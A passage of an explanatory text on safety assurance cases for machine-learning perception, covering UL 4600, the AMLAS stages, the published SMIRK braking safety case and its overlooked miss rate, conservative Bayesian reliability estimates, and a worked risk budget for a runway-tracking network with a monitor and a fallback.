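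These standards, like EASA's guidance, leave most numerical targets to the developer, which is a fair criticism of both. UL 4600 does this most openly. It sets no pass mark for performance and doesn't require a particular architecture or monitor. It lists hazards and questions that the developer has to address in a safety case, and an independent assessor checks whether the answers are sound. This allows new techniques, but developers of similar vehicles can choose different targets, and the outcome depends heavily on the quality of the argument and the competence of the assessor.

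## Building the safety argument for one system

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Engineers usually call it a safety case when safety is the only concern, and standards such as UL 4600 require one. Developers who rely on both a well-designed network and a monitor have to show in the safety case how the two together make the system safe enough.

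A safety case consists of claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. "The estimated offset is within 1 metre of the truth in 99.9% of images inside the ODD" is a claim, and test results from airports absent from the training data are evidence for it. The argument explains why those results support the claim, for instance because the test images cover the ODD in the right proportions. An assumption is something the developers rely on but don't prove in the case, for example that mechanics mount every camera at the same angle as on the test aircraft. Many teams draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, dividing the top claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one.

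### AMLAS, stage by stage

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a template argument for each stage of a network's development:

1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the network has to meet. An independent backup or a supervising person can reduce its share.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate that share into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. "Identify pedestrians in their correct position" might become a limit on how much larger than the pedestrian the network's box may be.
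3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect three separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The people who collect the verification set look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and they keep it from the developers.
4. **Learning.** Developers train several candidate networks, record their decisions and choose one using the internal test set.
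5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the chosen network on the verification set, prove properties of it, or do both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network, test the whole system in realistic scenarios, and show that it can detect the errors they predict and respond safely.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, so the acceptable level of risk has to come from the wider safety assessment. The template explicitly assumes that the requirements taken from that assessment are correct.

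Completeness is probably the hardest data requirement to meet. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. With seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 16,856 combinations, and developers have to explain why any missing from the data don't matter. They also caution that a proof of robustness to pixel changes below 0.06 reveals little about how a network performs in rain.

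Run-time error detection enters mainly at the deployment stage. This is late for a camera-based neural network that needs a monitor with its own sensors, so developers should define the monitor's role during scoping, when they decide how much the network must achieve alone.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking function that runs in a driving simulator, and publishes the complete safety case with its code and data. When the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a detector network with about 7.5 million weights looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image looks unfamiliar, and if so the car doesn't brake.

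The ODD is deliberately narrow. It covers a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but cannot counteract ghost braking. The out-of-distribution check is meant to prevent ghost braking, and the driver is the fallback when the check rejects a detection.

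Borg and colleagues count careful specification and transparent implementation as inherently safe design. These practices are useful, but the detector is still a standard model, and they don't rule out any particular error it could make. The radar condition comes closer to inherently safe design, because the network can't make the car brake on an empty road unless the radar is also wrong.

The verification set had about 209,000 images. They showed a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which the developers had used. The main results were:

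| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians correctly located within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as specified, 3% as applied | 0.13% | 2.3% |

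The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the check. It uses the check as its evidence that SMIRK rejects unfamiliar objects and as support for the deployment claims about monitoring and response.

The check removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. The trade-off is even worse than it looks, because about half of the detector's original false detections were real children in badly fitting boxes, for whom braking would have been right.

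The safety case also doesn't address two problems in the published figures. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. With the check, 2.3% of sequences have two or more misses, which meets only the 3% limit.

The other problem concerns the construction worker, the only man in the verification set. He accounts for 2,546 (92%) of the additional misses, perhaps because his clothes look least like those in the training images. He appears in about a third of the images, so the complete system misses him in roughly 8% of the images that show him within 50 metres. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average over all three people is well below it. Borg and colleagues analysed the child separately and found that the system met the limits for him, but they didn't analyse the worker separately.

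The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. The system braked for every pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23 cases. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The system never braked for a shape, and repeating all the scenarios with small random changes produced no failures. The scenarios weren't a random sample of real encounters, but even if they had been, braking in all 50 pedestrian runs would still be compatible with a failure to brake in about 6% of cases.

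Borg and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. The simulator contains only scripted objects, so the system has encountered few kinds of unfamiliar object. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes share a simpler one. The check is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Even this very limited function required 34 items of documentation and evidence.

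### From evidence to a probability of failure

SMIRK's limits apply to images and short sequences, and they don't indicate how often a car would hit someone. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) try to derive a reliability claim from development evidence and operating experience. The claim is about p, the probability of failure on a demand (such as one image to classify), with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation.

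Evidence from development provides a starting belief about p. In one illustration, the inputs lie along a line and are all equally likely. Developers prove that the network is locally robust around each known example. If the proofs cover all but a fraction ε of the line, and each example's correct answer holds throughout the stretch around it, then p is at most ε. An assessor might have confidence θ of, say, 90% in these conditions and in the verification tool.

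The assessor then updates this belief using n demands without failure. A normal Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible value of p, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only θ and ε and assumes the least favourable distribution compatible with them. For a target p* above ε, the resulting confidence that p is no greater than p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

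Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that p is at most 1 in 10,000, and the target is 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 demands without failure, the assessor can be at least 99.3% confident that the system meets the target. The calculation is pessimistic because it assigns the remaining 10% probability to values of p just above the target, where failure-free operation reduces it least.

A justified starting belief is hard to find for camera images. Robustness proofs around known images usually don't cover even the next frame of the same landing, so they leave ε close to 1. The method suits a steering controller with two inputs much better.

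An assessor could instead base the starting belief on the quality of the data and training, but Zhao and colleagues consider how to turn that quality into a number an open problem. Their calculation also assumes that demands are independent and that the network and its operating conditions don't change. They had not yet tried the framework on a real system.

### An argument for the runway network

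All these probabilities depend on the conditions in which the network works, so the runway argument has to begin with its ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* derives the ODD from the aircraft's operating concept in five steps:

1. Describe who will use the system, for what tasks and in which scenarios.
2. Define the conditions in which the whole system must work.
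3. Divide the system into functions and identify those that need a network.
4. Derive the network's own ODD, with ranges and distributions for each parameter.
5. Use that ODD to guide the network's architecture, especially its choice of inputs.

The network's ODD has to be more detailed than the system's operating conditions. For example, "daylight landings" might become ranges for the sun's height, its direction relative to the camera and image brightness. Developers should be able to trace each range to the condition it came from. The scenarios in the first step must include some outside the intended conditions, so developers have to consider the fallback early. For a collision-avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same task. However, the method meets only some of EASA's objectives and can't provide a complete assurance case.

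Suppose the developers have defined the ODD and chosen a network that finds runway markings, with ordinary geometry to calculate the offset and yaw. The monitor uses inertial and satellite measurements. The developers' top claim could be that at most one in 10 million landings has an undetected pose error large enough to take the aircraft off the runway. An error counts as undetected if the monitor detects it too late for the fallback to help.

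Let d be the share of landings with a dangerous error, m the share of those errors that the monitor misses or detects too late, and f the share of timely warnings after which the fallback fails. A separate allowance, c, covers causes that defeat the network and the monitor together. The top claim then requires

d × (m + f) + c ≤ 10⁻⁷

Failures of the fallback are included because they have the same result as a missed error. One possible division is:

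| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Design: a dangerous error occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 landings | Landings at unseen airports across the ODD; tests for the influence of shadows and weather, in metres of offset; a proof that the controller tolerates errors of up to 1 metre | Errors above 1 metre that recur at one sun angle; test runways that also appear in the training images |
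| Monitoring: the monitor misses at most 4 in 10,000 dangerous errors | Its record on this network's own errors, counted by episode | A slow drift that stays below the alarm threshold; a later change to the network |
| Independence: shared causes defeat both in at most 5 in 100 million landings | Separate sensors, power and software; a search for shared data and assumptions | One wrong runway survey used by both the geometry and the monitor |
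| Fallback: it fails after at most 1 in 10,000 timely warnings | Timed tests from the worst permitted speed, offset and yaw, with the camera disconnected | A permitted state from which the aircraft leaves the runway before the fallback can stop the drift |

These figures use up the whole allowance, including the half set aside for shared causes. By the 3/n rule, supporting the design figure with 95% confidence takes 30,000 representative landings without a dangerous error. The monitoring figure takes 7,500 dangerous errors, all caught in time, and the fallback figure takes 30,000 activations, all successful. If the design figure holds, collecting 7,500 dangerous errors would take at least 75 million landings. Developers would therefore have to provoke most of them and argue that the provoked errors resemble those that occur in service.

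Confirming the independence figure from landings alone would take 60 million of them without a joint failure, so before the system enters service the figure has to rest mainly on engineering analysis. It is the weakest part of the argument. Even with 95% confidence in each of the four branches, the 5% doubts would add up to 20%, leaving only 80% confidence in the total.

The fallback claim already has a defeater. At 20 metres per second and 15 degrees of yaw, an aircraft drifts 13 metres during the reaction and recovery times assumed earlier, which exceeds its 10-metre limit. The developers could provide a faster fallback, lower the speed or reduce the permitted yaw, which would have to be below about 6 degrees for an aircraft already 5 metres off when the trouble begins. Any of these changes would also affect the design and monitoring tests.

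### Confirmation bias and the missing failure rate

People who write a safety case start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collect evidence for it. This invites confirmation bias, and a tidy tree of claims can make weak evidence look stronger. SMIRK shows how easily a team acting in good faith can miss a problem. The team expected distant children to be difficult and examined them closely, but overlooked the figures for the construction worker in the same published results.

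Assurance 2.0, an approach by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses this bias by making doubts part of the case. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Developers record and investigate each defeater, then refute it, change the system, or openly accept the remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater could have been "the check may reject people in unfamiliar clothes". Testing it would have meant calculating the miss rate for each person separately, which takes minutes.

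A team can still choose to list only the doubts it knows it can answer, so someone else should look for defeaters too. Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent for more critical networks. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led SMIRK's verification, which gave it some independence. However, the three authors who met to judge whether the system satisfied its two main machine-learning safety requirements all came from the organisations that had developed the network. An outside assessor with access to the raw results would be a stronger safeguard, and the decision to publish everything makes this possible.

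Another valid objection is that even a sound argument structure doesn't produce a failure rate. SMIRK's 93% accuracy limit came from an example in AMLAS. The team checked that SMIRK could meet it, but meeting it doesn't establish how many collisions would occur. The runway budget does produce a rate, but half of that rate is an allowance for shared causes, based on judgement.

Service data can correct such judgements, but only slowly for the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before service that the rate of undetected dangerous errors is at most one in 100 million landings. After a million landings without such an error, conservative Bayesian inference raises confidence in the target of one in 10 million from 90% to only 90.8%. Reaching 99.3% takes 30 million such landings. A single undetected dangerous error would reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the assessor's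 original 90% might have rested entirely on a belief that such errors never happen.

The operator can check the design claim much sooner. If dangerous errors occur in one in 10,000 landings, the operator should find about ten in the first 100,000. Thirty would be strong evidence against the claim, even if the monitor had caught them all and no aircraft had left the runway. To count them all, the operator has to record every landing and later compare the network's estimates with an accurate position from another source, because counting only alarms would leave out the errors the monitor missed. Zhao and colleagues describe putting a system into service under restrictions and relaxing them as confidence grows. For the runway network, the operator could start with dry runways in daylight and return to those conditions if the count is too high.
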